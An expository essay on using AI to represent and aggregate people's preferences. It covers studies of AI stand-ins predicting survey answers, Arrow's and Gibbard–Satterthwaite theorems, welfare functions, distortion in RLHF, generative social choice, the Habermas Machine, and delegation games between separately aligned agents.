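Proposals for AI that votes on behalf of citizens, or of investors as in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), usually rely on a language model to predict what each person would say. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most thorough tests of such prediction. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for money. The researchers gave a language model different amounts of this information and had it predict how each person would answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. They withheld the person's answer to the question being predicted and removed questions that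 overlapped too closely with the interview.

| Source of the answers | Match with the person's original answers |
| --- | --- |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model given survey answers | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given both | 72.8% |
| Model given both and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
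| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics was barely more useful than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. Adding the interview and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap between the model's accuracy and how consistently people repeated their own answers. But the extra information did not help with the economic games, where the model did no better than guessing the average. So an agent may be fairly good at predicting Rosa's opinions and still be poor at predicting what she would do with her money.

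*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker results. The researchers built an AI stand-in for each participant from the person's answers to more than 500 questions, then brought the participants back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and those of their stand-ins averaged only 0.20, and was lower on political subjects. On a measure of how close the answers were, where 100% is a perfect match, the stand-ins scored 74.8%, while the same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person. Other models, including the newer Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

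The two scores are not directly comparable because they use different measures. Peng and colleagues' task was probably harder, because it took the stand-ins further from what their humans had already discussed. Park and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in most of their tests and had long interviews to draw on. A vote on an unfamiliar tax seems closer to Peng and colleagues' task.

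*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) reports a more direct test on policies that people had not yet rated. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from the programmes of Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and his coauthors trained six language models on some of these choices and had them predict others. The models predicted better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always prefer Bolsonaro's, so they had learned something about when individuals prefer the other side's proposals. They did this even though all six are now well behind the best models available.

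AI predicts some people better than others. Peng and colleagues' stand-ins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points when the model had only demographic facts, and 5.2 points when it had the interview and surveys. How consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later also differed by 5.2 points between groups, so part of the apparent unfairness may arise because some groups' answers are less stable.

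Stand-ins also vary less than people do. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the stand-ins' answers were less spread out than the humans' for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues found that answers based on demographic facts had 70% of the human spread, and that richer information raised this to 87%. The stand-ins were also more consistent partisans than the real participants, so they tend to leave out voters such as conservatives who want strict climate laws. The average correlation between their attitudes and their ideology was 0.57 with demographic facts and 0.38 with richer information, compared with 0.26 for the real participants.

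### Standing in for someone in a group

An agent may not need to copy a person's every answer to represent them. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that exact copying is too strict a test because differences in wording may not affect the decision, but also too lax because small errors can build up as people respond to one another. They propose comparing outcomes instead. A set of AI representatives is good if replacing people with them leaves each member's expected value from the group's decision about the same.

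Jarrett and colleagues used data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write a participant's criticism from the question, the draft and that person's opinion. They tested the models on 462 people not in the training data.

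When the trained models replaced one or all members of a group, the members' estimated agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did noticeably worse. But another AI model, rather than the people themselves, estimated the agreement, and the stand-ins wrote only the criticisms, with access to the opinion of the person they replaced. Jarrett and colleagues recommend using such agents to simulate decision procedures before people adopt those procedures, and do not advocate replacing people in real decisions.

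A test based on outcomes can also miss a failure to represent someone. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If a stand-in left out a dissenter's criticism that the mediator would have ignored anyway, the result would be the same and the stand-in would pass. Similarly, if 90 of 100 residents favour the land tax and Rosa opposes it, an agent that votes yes for her doesn't change the outcome. But the vote then records nine opponents instead of ten, and politicians often pay attention to the size of the opposition.

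### How errors can change the result

AI proxies' mistakes about individuals may cancel out when many people vote. Suppose a share *a* = 52% of voters favour option A, the other 48% favour option B, and each voter has an AI proxy. If the proxies misread a fraction *x* of A's supporters and a fraction *y* of B's supporters, A's share of the proxy vote is *a*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *a*)*y*.

If the proxies are wrong 10% of the time on both sides, A keeps 46.8 points, gains 4.8 from misread supporters of B, and still wins with 51.6%. In a large electorate, errors narrow the lead but do not reverse it, as long as the error rate is the same on both sides and below half. In a group of only 100 people, A would lose by chance about a quarter of the time, even if the errors were independent.

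Now suppose the proxies misread 10% of A's supporters but only 2% of B's. A keeps 46.8 points and gains 0.96 from B, so it loses with 47.8%. These proxies misread only 6.2% of voters, compared with 10% in the first case, yet they elect the wrong option. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a proxy vote would produce the right winner, and it is more important to know whether the errors favour one side.

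Some evidence on group-level results is encouraging. Gudiño-Rosero found that adding AI predictions to a sample of Brazilian voters gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. In the computer simulations of *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), AI delegates that filled in for absent voters came closer to the results of full turnout as they saw more rounds of voting. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that language models could produce unbiased estimates for a population, even though they predicted individuals poorly, when the estimates were corrected with real answers from some of the people. This correction fixes the population estimate but not the individual predictions, so Rosa's own proxy may be as wrong as before.

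Without such a correction, the errors can lean heavily in one direction. In Atkinson and Saproza's study, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. The distance formula, using experts' ratings of the parties, recommended the AfD to 19%, and about 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to fewer than 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Atkinson and Saproza could not determine why. If millions of people used the same model, they would all get advice that leans the same way.

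### Prediction and consent

Even a perfect proxy is open to the objection that correctly predicting a person's choice is not the same as getting her consent. If a neighbour rightly guesses that Rosa would sell her bicycle for $100, takes it and leaves the money, Rosa has still not agreed to the sale. Under the common law of agency, as Kolt explains, the relationship begins only when the principal agrees that the agent may act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so.

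The usual reply is that people could authorise an AI once, in general terms, and then review its decisions and override any they dislike. People already sign powers of attorney that cover decisions they cannot foresee. If Rosa knows what she has signed up for and can easily check and reverse a vote, she seems to have consented to it. The strength of this reply depends on whether people actually check.

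Evidence from a live platform suggests that most people do not revise the opinions their AI agents submit for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join discussions on their behalf, often while the user is away. Users can edit anything the agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only 8 had revised one.

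The other 83 may have been happy with what their agents wrote, or felt that too little was at stake to bother. But some evidence suggests that the agents did not express their users' views very precisely. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 means identical. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions.

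People may also dislike delegating even when they can change their instructions. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which artificial agents played a group game for the participants. Most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played the game themselves, possibly because some had ended up with much more than others.

Overriding an agent also gets harder the more it does. Low and colleagues found that when a user corrected an agent's profile, the change affected only its future contributions, and the user had to find and fix each earlier one separately. In an election, a correction made after the count would be useless. Rosa's agent could avoid this by interviewing her about the land tax before it voted, and the figures from Habermolt suggest that the interview would make its vote more distinctively hers. But interviewing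 her before every vote would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

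## Combining conflicting interests into one instruction

Even if every resident of Rosa's town had an AI agent that knew exactly how that resident would vote, the town would still have to turn the votes into one decision. An AI system that serves a company's shareholders or a city's residents likewise needs a rule for what to do when they disagree, and every known rule has serious drawbacks.

Conflicting interests can be hard to combine even among three people. Rosa and her neighbours Sam and Tara have a small grant for their courtyard, and they ask an AI system to spend it on whatever most of them prefer.

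| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosa | Bike shed | Trees | Playground |
| Sam | Trees | Playground | Bike shed |
| Tara | Playground | Bike shed | Trees |

Rosa and Tara prefer the shed to the trees, Rosa and Sam prefer the trees to the playground, and Sam and Tara prefer the playground to the shed. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whatever the AI builds, two of the three would have preferred something else. If the AI holds a vote between two options and then another between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

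Many disagreements don't produce cycles. If the neighbours were deciding how much to spend, each might have a favourite amount and like other amounts less the further they were from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed that majority voting on them yields a consistent ranking when the number of voters is odd. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the cyclic preferences aren't single-peaked, whatever order the options are placed in. Someone with single-peaked preferences over three options never ranks the middle one last, but each of the courtyard options is somebody's last choice.

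### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could do better than majority voting. He considered rules that take each person's ranking of the options and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings people might have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
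- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of at least two people ranks three or more options. Majority voting between pairs fails the social ordering condition, and other rules fail other conditions. A developer who wants an AI to combine rankings therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

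The usual candidate is independence. Suppose the neighbours have to hire one of four builders, Ash, Birch, Cole and Dunn. The AI uses the Borda count, which here gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a last. Rosa and Sam both rank the builders in alphabetical order. Tara ranks Birch first, then Ash, Cole and Dunn. Ash beats Birch by 8 points to 7.

Now suppose Tara moves Ash to the bottom of her list. Ash drops to 6 points and Birch wins with 7. None of the three has changed their mind about whether Ash is better than Birch, yet the group's ranking of the two has reversed because of where Tara placed Cole and Dunn.

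### Rewards for lying

Tara may not think that Ash is the worst builder. She prefers Birch, and she gets Birch by lying. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. According to *Strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities*, such a rule is attractive because people don't have to think about what anyone else will do.

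Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, independently proved in 1973 and 1975 that this is almost impossible to achieve. Their result concerns rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. As *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* sets it out, at least one of the following is true of every such rule:

- One person can always choose the winner.
- Only two options can ever win.
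- Some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting.

An equivalent version uses unanimity, which *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) defines as the rule choosing an option whenever it is everyone's favourite. With three or more options, any rule that is unanimous and strategy-proof for all possible rankings is dictatorial.

Replacing ballots with conversation would not remove the incentive to exaggerate. Gibbard also proved a more general theorem, which according to Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* covers any deterministic process of collective decision. An AI that interviewed all three neighbours at length and then followed a fixed procedure would still sometimes reward one of them for exaggerating. If the AI instead picked one neighbour at random and followed that person's ranking, nobody could gain by lying, but few people would want a city to choose its budget that way.

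Personal AI agents could make strategic lying more common. To lie usefully, Tara has to guess how the others will vote and work out which false ranking would help her, and most voters would not bother. An agent directly aligned with her could do this in every vote, unless she cared about honesty or the voting rules penalized lying.

### Adding up welfare

Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Tara's false ranking would be less damaging if the AI knew she only slightly preferred Birch. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use rankings alone. One way around it is therefore to measure how well off each option would make each person, and combine these measurements, called utilities, using a social welfare function.

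Korinek and Balwit describe two standard functions. The utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility with equal weight. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the utility of the worst-off person. A third function, common in bargaining theory, multiplies everyone's utilities. The three can rank the same options differently, even in a simple case.

Suppose an AI system divides a reservoir's water among four farmers. Three have large farms and would get the same utility as one another under each of three plans. The fourth has a small farm at the end of the canal.

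| Plan | Each large farmer | Small farmer | Sum | Product | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 25 | 1,372 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 6 | 21 | 750 | 5 |

Plan X has the highest sum, Y has the highest product, and Z is best for whoever is worst off. All three are Pareto efficient, because switching from any one to another harms somebody. X would win a majority vote by three to one, with the small farmer opposed. The AI's developer could defend any of the plans with a respectable theory of fairness.

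The example also relies on a point of utility meaning the same thing for every farmer. If the small farmer reported utilities ten times as large (0, 40 and 60), plan Z would have the highest sum, at 75, and Y would be best for the worst-off person. Y would still have the highest product, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten. But the ranking by product depends on where each person's zero is set. Adding 10 points to each of the small farmer's original utilities, making them 10, 14 and 16, would give X the highest product but leave the ranking by sum unchanged.

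Each method of combining interests requires a different comparison. Adding up people's gains and losses requires a common unit. Prioritizing the worst-off requires a way to tell who is worse off. Multiplying people's gains requires a meaningful zero point for each person, such as how well they would do if the group reached no agreement.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for using a sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how alignment researchers have applied it to AI. Suppose that the AI and all the people it serves follow the standard axioms of expected utility theory, share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

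U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. In the water example, suppose each large farmer has a weight of 1 and the small farmer a weight of *w*. The totals are 30 for X, 21 + 4*w* for Y and 15 + 6*w* for Z. X wins if *w* is below 2.25, Y wins between 2.25 and 3, and Z wins above 3. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who did not know which of these people they would be should treat each as equally likely. But equal weights determine the choice only if everyone's utility is measured on the same scale.

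Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not rule out such comparisons, but argue that they are moral judgements, which utility theory cannot supply. For example, if one person finds a mask inconvenient and another could become severely ill without it, most people would give the illness more weight. In practice, people who know that the AI adds up strengths of preference also have a reason to exaggerate theirs, as the small farmer's inflated numbers show.

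Korinek and Balwit warn that imposing a bad social welfare function would cause harm even if done with the best intentions. They consider a perfectly altruistic operator who gives an AI society's preferences. If the operator misread those preferences, or if the preferences later changed, the supposed altruist would become a dictator.

### Acting only on agreement

Korinek and Balwit offer a weaker test as a fallback, which requires an AI to respect only the preferences that nearly everyone shares. Rights are a common way to express these preferences. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law, for example, rule out certain treatment of people without ranking all the remaining possibilities. Where society has no preferred choice, it may still agree that operators should be free to choose, for example, how to design a product.

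This fallback avoids the need to add up welfare, but it is least useful when people disagree most. Rosa, Sam and Tara disagree on every comparison between the shed, the trees and the playground. The fallback would stop the AI from spending their grant on something all three disliked, but it could not help the AI choose between these three projects.

Requiring less than unanimous agreement would settle more questions, though it could bring back cycles. Suppose 90% support counts as near-universal agreement. In a cycle of ten options, each beats the next and the tenth beats the first. Anyone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most nine of those ten comparisons, so all ten can have 90% support if the disagreement is spread evenly across them. With nine options or fewer, such a cycle is impossible. Real opinions would rarely fall into this pattern, but an AI choosing among thousands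 of possible policies would have too many options to rule it out.

### Training on pooled preferences

Developers of language models already combine conflicting preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers. Researchers first designed the method around one person's preferences, but companies usually pool the comparisons of many people. The scores then rank answers in the same order as a version of the Borda count, the rule that Tara exploited.

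Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this could cost the group. They assume that each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each answer and prefers answer *x* to answer *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where β measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If someone picks their worst possible answer over their best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The "distortion" of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half of what they could have had.

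Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. This comes to about 2.34 when β is 4.6. To see why, suppose about 19% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from any other answer. The remaining 81% get nothing from A and 0.1 from each of the others. With β at 4.6, A wins half its comparisons with every other answer, and the others win half their comparisons with one another. The average utility of A is about 0.19 and that of each other answer is about 0.08, but even an unlimited number of these comparisons would not reveal the difference. The minority cares much more, and a single choice between two answers carries too little information about how much.

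Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. RLHF's worst-case distortion is much higher. It can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the pairs of answers shown to users are not drawn independently.

Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons are between a popular answer, C, and either A or B. Most users get a little from A and nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. Because of this minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, and so gets a higher score. But developers usually keep a model close to its behaviour before this training, and the original model almost never produced C. The trained model therefore gives answer B, even though nearly everyone would prefer A.

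These are worst cases in a mathematical model, and the paper did not measure how far any deployed system departs from what its users want. It also does not establish how RLHF performs when the compared answers come from the model's own usual output, which may be closer to actual practice. Still, the results show that a developer can follow a standard method, collect unlimited honest feedback and serve the group badly. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, fits its scores in the same way, so its top model is not necessarily the most useful on average.

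### Statements that represent different groups

Another approach is to describe the range of opinion instead of reducing it to a single ranking. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to write a short list of statements that represents a population in proportion to its views. A language model can write options that nobody had proposed, whereas ordinary voting requires someone to fix the options beforehand. In the Brexit referendum, for example, voters could not choose a compromise between staying in the European Union and leaving it completely.

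The aim is a guarantee called balanced justified representation. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, with each statement assigned to 20 of them. The list fails if there is another statement that 20 or more people would all rate at or above a certain level, while each of them rates their assigned statement below that level. Under this guarantee, a group that is large enough to deserve a statement and united enough to share one is never completely ignored.

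The method builds the list one statement at a time:

1. A language model looks for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly. The measure of success is the lowest rating within the group.
2. The system predicts how each person would rate the statement, assigns it to the 20 who would like it most, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats the process with the people who remain.

Fish and colleagues proved that this procedure meets the guarantee if the language model always finds the best statement and predicts ratings perfectly. They then tried it with GPT-4o, which does neither. It read the opinions of 100 Americans on abortion and produced five statements: three clearly for abortion rights, one clearly against, and one that expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers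 assigned 20 of them to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements without the procedure, the figure was 78.

The high scores partly reflect the generous matching, and the gap between 84 and 78 is small for a sample of 100. A closer test checked for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other list. It would have taken a group of 20 to violate the guarantee, but the largest had five members for the list made with the procedure and nine for the simpler one. The test covered only the statements GPT-4o had already written, so it could not rule out a violation by some other statement.

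In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the theory to imperfect language models. Their guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow, and it applies to a list with a limit on its total word count. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion, statements expressing it get nine-tenths of the space. Their system outperformed four simpler methods on all four sets of opinions tested, which came from drug reviews and a public discussion of how to improve a city.

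For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend also letting participants vote on one another's statements, and accepting the AI's list only if none of these statements reveals a neglected group. This would partly protect against errors and against people who hide instructions to the AI in their answers. But a proportional list still leaves the decision to someone else. For example, a legislature that received the five statements on abortion would know more about public opinion but would still have to write one law.

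### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and designed to produce a single statement that a whole group can accept. Groups of up to five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. As in Jarrett and colleagues' data, members gave their opinions, criticized a draft group statement and then received a revised one. For both the draft and the revision, one language model wrote many possible statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a rule for ranked votes. Each question took about 15 minutes.

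The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, but not after simply reading one another's opinions. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that the predicted vote contributed most to the statements' popularity, so the rule for combining preferences seems to have mattered more than skilful drafting.

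The system's first statement weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised one gave minority views more than their share. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the group should count each person equally or care most about its unhappiest member. The extra weight could also reward people for writing harsher criticisms than they believed. The Schulze method is also subject to Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, although that may rarely matter when a few people are looking for common ground.

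The experiments provide little evidence about cities or countries. To find common ground among 1,000 residents, the essay suggests dividing them into 100 groups of ten, combining the groups' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the results. People could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has shown that this works, and a minority spread evenly across the groups might lose a little of its message at each step. Larger groups might also end up with bland statements that hardly anyone objects to because they leave the disputed questions open.

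The participants never spoke to one another directly. This may make people more candid, but it gives them little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out what they agreed. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a related criticism, arguing that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

### Institutions that function anyway

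Social choice theorems such as Arrow's do not stop parliaments from passing budgets or boards from choosing chief executives, so they should not stop AI systems from serving groups. This is a reply to the political scientist William Riker, who interpreted Arrow's theorem as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

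This reply is right that the theorems rule out a perfect procedure for all possible preferences, but don't establish how often an ordinary procedure goes wrong or how much harm results. Real preferences are often close to single-peaked, and constitutions keep some options off the ballot. A chair who controls the order of votes can end a cycle, even if the result is somewhat arbitrary. The theorems apply equally to people and machines, so they are no reason to think that AI would combine preferences worse than a parliament does.

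However, arbitrary rules are tolerable largely because of the circumstances in which they are used. A parliament's voting procedure is public, and members who lose one vote can campaign, bargain or try again. By contrast, many of the people affected by the pooling rule in RLHF have never heard of it. An AI could also apply one rule to millions of decisions, so that the same people lose every time. For example, if it divided the reservoir by the highest sum, the small farmer would get no water in any season.

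Christiano proposed leaving parliaments and boards to combine conflicting interests and having AI carry out their decisions. That works as long as the instructions are complete. But if a water board tells its AI to share the reservoir "fairly", the AI still has to choose between different ways to divide the water.

Some proposals postpone this choice. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want governments, firms and powerful AI systems to follow the "will of humanity", which they define as everyone's considered preferences about all possible futures. They accept that reaching a decision requires a rule for combining these preferences, but do not say which rule is right. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, doubts that any design could permanently resolve the problem, because a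 fully transparent system with a well-specified goal can still serve one group at another's expense. LaCroix wants institutions to keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides, and to let the people it affects contest the answer.

### Negotiated norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each kind of AI system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than with humanity's combined preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user within limits that protect others. Different systems could then serve different people, as long as each met the standards for its role.

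One advantage is that self-interested parties could accept such norms, whereas companies and governments have little incentive to build an AI that weighs everyone's interests impartially. Norms are also easier to compute with. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's preferences would face the same problem as central planners, who could never gather and process enough information about what people wanted. And norms can protect claims that a majority would ignore. If most users said they would enjoy AI-written copies of copyrighted stories, a norm could still give the copyright holders a veto.

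The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States shows that people can negotiate such standards. In the early 2000s, critics objected that the allocation system might discriminate against older people and ignore medical urgency. Patients, doctors and others debated what should count, and the resulting algorithm weighs ten factors. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites it as a success that doctors and patient groups widely praised. But the process took 20 years, and AI systems may take on new roles much faster.

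Where people can't agree in time, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms they would have agreed on. If the AI affects few other people, each party can run its own system. Disagreement is more dangerous when the AI affects many, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties would at least accept minimal safety standards. Relying on hypothetical agreement again requires predicting what people would say, and the result depends on who the AI includes in the imagined negotiation and how much power each of them has.

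Choosing norms is also a collective decision, so the theorems still apply. Suppose the farmers agree that the AI should choose the plan with the highest total utility among those that give every farmer at least a minimum utility. With no minimum it chooses X, with a minimum of 4 it chooses Y, and with a minimum of 5 it chooses Z. The large farmers would want no minimum, and the small farmer would want 5. The farmers may find it easier to agree on a rule for every season than on each year's plan, especially if they do not know who will have the dry fields next time. But if the large farmers can take the water without any agreement, they have little reason to accept a minimum.

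## When separately aligned agents fail to cooperate

Suppose two of the farmers never agree on a rule for the reservoir, and each uses an AI agent to run the pumps. Each agent can hold back or pump hard. The table shows the farmers' profits for the season in thousands of dollars, with the first farmer's listed first.

| | Second agent holds back | Second agent pumps hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
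| First agent pumps hard | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first farmer earns more if the first agent pumps hard, whatever the second agent does. The first farmer earns 5 instead of 3 if the second agent holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The same is true for the second farmer. Two agents that each maximize only their own farmer's profit will therefore both pump hard. The farmers then earn a total of 2 when they could have earned 6, so the welfare regret, the gap between the best possible total and the actual one, is 4.

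Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents are perfectly aligned with their farmers, and neither has made a mistake. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent could do better for its farmer by changing only its own choice. An agent that held back while the other pumped hard would cut its farmer's profit from 1 to 0, and the farmer could reasonably call that disloyal.

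A contract would solve the problem. Suppose each farmer promises to pay the other 3 if their own agent pumps hard. Pumping hard while the other agent holds back now earns 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from holding back too. Holding back while the other agent pumps hard earns 0 + 3 = 3, which is more than the 1 from pumping hard too. Loyal agents would therefore both hold back. But someone has to measure the pumping and collect the payments, and making the agents more loyal would not provide a way to do this.

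### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general account of such cases. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of the agents' choices has one set of payoffs for the agents, based on the goals they actually pursue, and another for the principals. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road, and congestion makes either road worse if both cars take it.

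| Routes | Payoffs by the cars' goals | Payoffs to the passengers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First motorway, second beach road | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First beach road, second motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the beach road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The first passenger prefers the beach road, but both cars favour the motorway and take it, so the passengers get a total of 5 when they could have had 10. Better cooperation between the cars might not fix this, because the two ways of splitting up are equally good by the cars' own goals, but one of them gives the passengers only 6. Better alignment would fix it, because a car that shared the first passenger's preference would take the beach road and leave the motorway to the other car. For the two farmers, whose agents are already aligned, only better cooperation would help.

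Sourbut and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the principals can lose. They use average welfare instead of the total, so the farmers' regret is 2 on their scale. The theorem is

ŵₘₐₓ − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(wₘₐₓ − w₀)] + R

where *n* is the number of principals and a hat marks quantities that belong to the principals instead of the agents. The left side is the principals' regret: their best possible average welfare minus what they get. The right side has a term for each of three problems:

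- Misalignment: (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ). IAᵢ measures how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's, from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. m̂ᵢ is the strength of the principal's preferences, and K is a constant that depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.
- Failed cooperation: r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − CC)(wₘₐₓ − w₀)]. By the agents' own goals, wₘₐₓ is their best possible average welfare, w₀ is the lowest they could get in an equilibrium, and wₑ is the lowest they could get given the mistakes they make. CC, their collective capability, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the gap between w₀ and wₘₐₓ they can make up by working together. The factor r converts the agents' units into the principals'.
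- Miscalibrated weighting: R = (1/n) × Σ (m̂ᵢ − r mᵢ)dᵢ. Here mᵢ is the strength of an agent's preferences, and dᵢ is how much better the principals' best outcome would be for that agent than the actual one, on a standardised scale. R can be zero if every agent's preferences are stronger or weaker than its principal's by the same factor, or if all the agents want the same thing.

For the farmers, misalignment and miscalibration are both zero, and r is 1. The agents make no mistakes, so w₀ and wₑ are both 1. Since wₘₐₓ is 3 and the agents do not cooperate, the cooperation term is (1 − 0) × (3 − 1) = 2, which equals the farmers' regret. If the agents could close half of the gap, the limit would fall to 1.

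Even perfectly aligned agents that cooperate perfectly can choose a plan with a lower total benefit if they weight their principals badly. Suppose plan P gives Rosa 6 and Sam 2, while plan Q gives Rosa 5 and Sam 9. Q has the higher total, 14 to 8. But if Rosa's agent multiplies her numbers by ten, to 60 and 50, it still ranks the plans as she does, so it is perfectly aligned. If it then cooperates with Sam's agent to maximize the sum of the two agents' numbers, they choose P, 62 to 59. P is Pareto efficient because switching to Q would make Rosa worse off. Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfect alignment and cooperation guarantee only Pareto efficiency. In practice, the lopsided weights might come from one agent's greater bargaining power.

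Sourbut and colleagues proved that a game with perfectly aligned and individually competent agents can have a single equilibrium that is almost as bad for the principals as possible, even if the agents want nearly the same thing. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two players each name a price between $2 and $100. Both receive the lower price, and then $2 passes from the player who named more to the player who named less. Both would much rather end up near $100 than near $2. But if one names $100, the other does better by naming $99, to which the best reply is $98, and so on down to $2.

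The theorem gives an upper limit, so a high value on the right-hand side makes a large loss possible but not certain. The theorem also covers only the principals in the game. If the farmers' agents agreed to limit supply to raise the price of grain, the farmers' regret would fall, but people who buy bread would be worse off.

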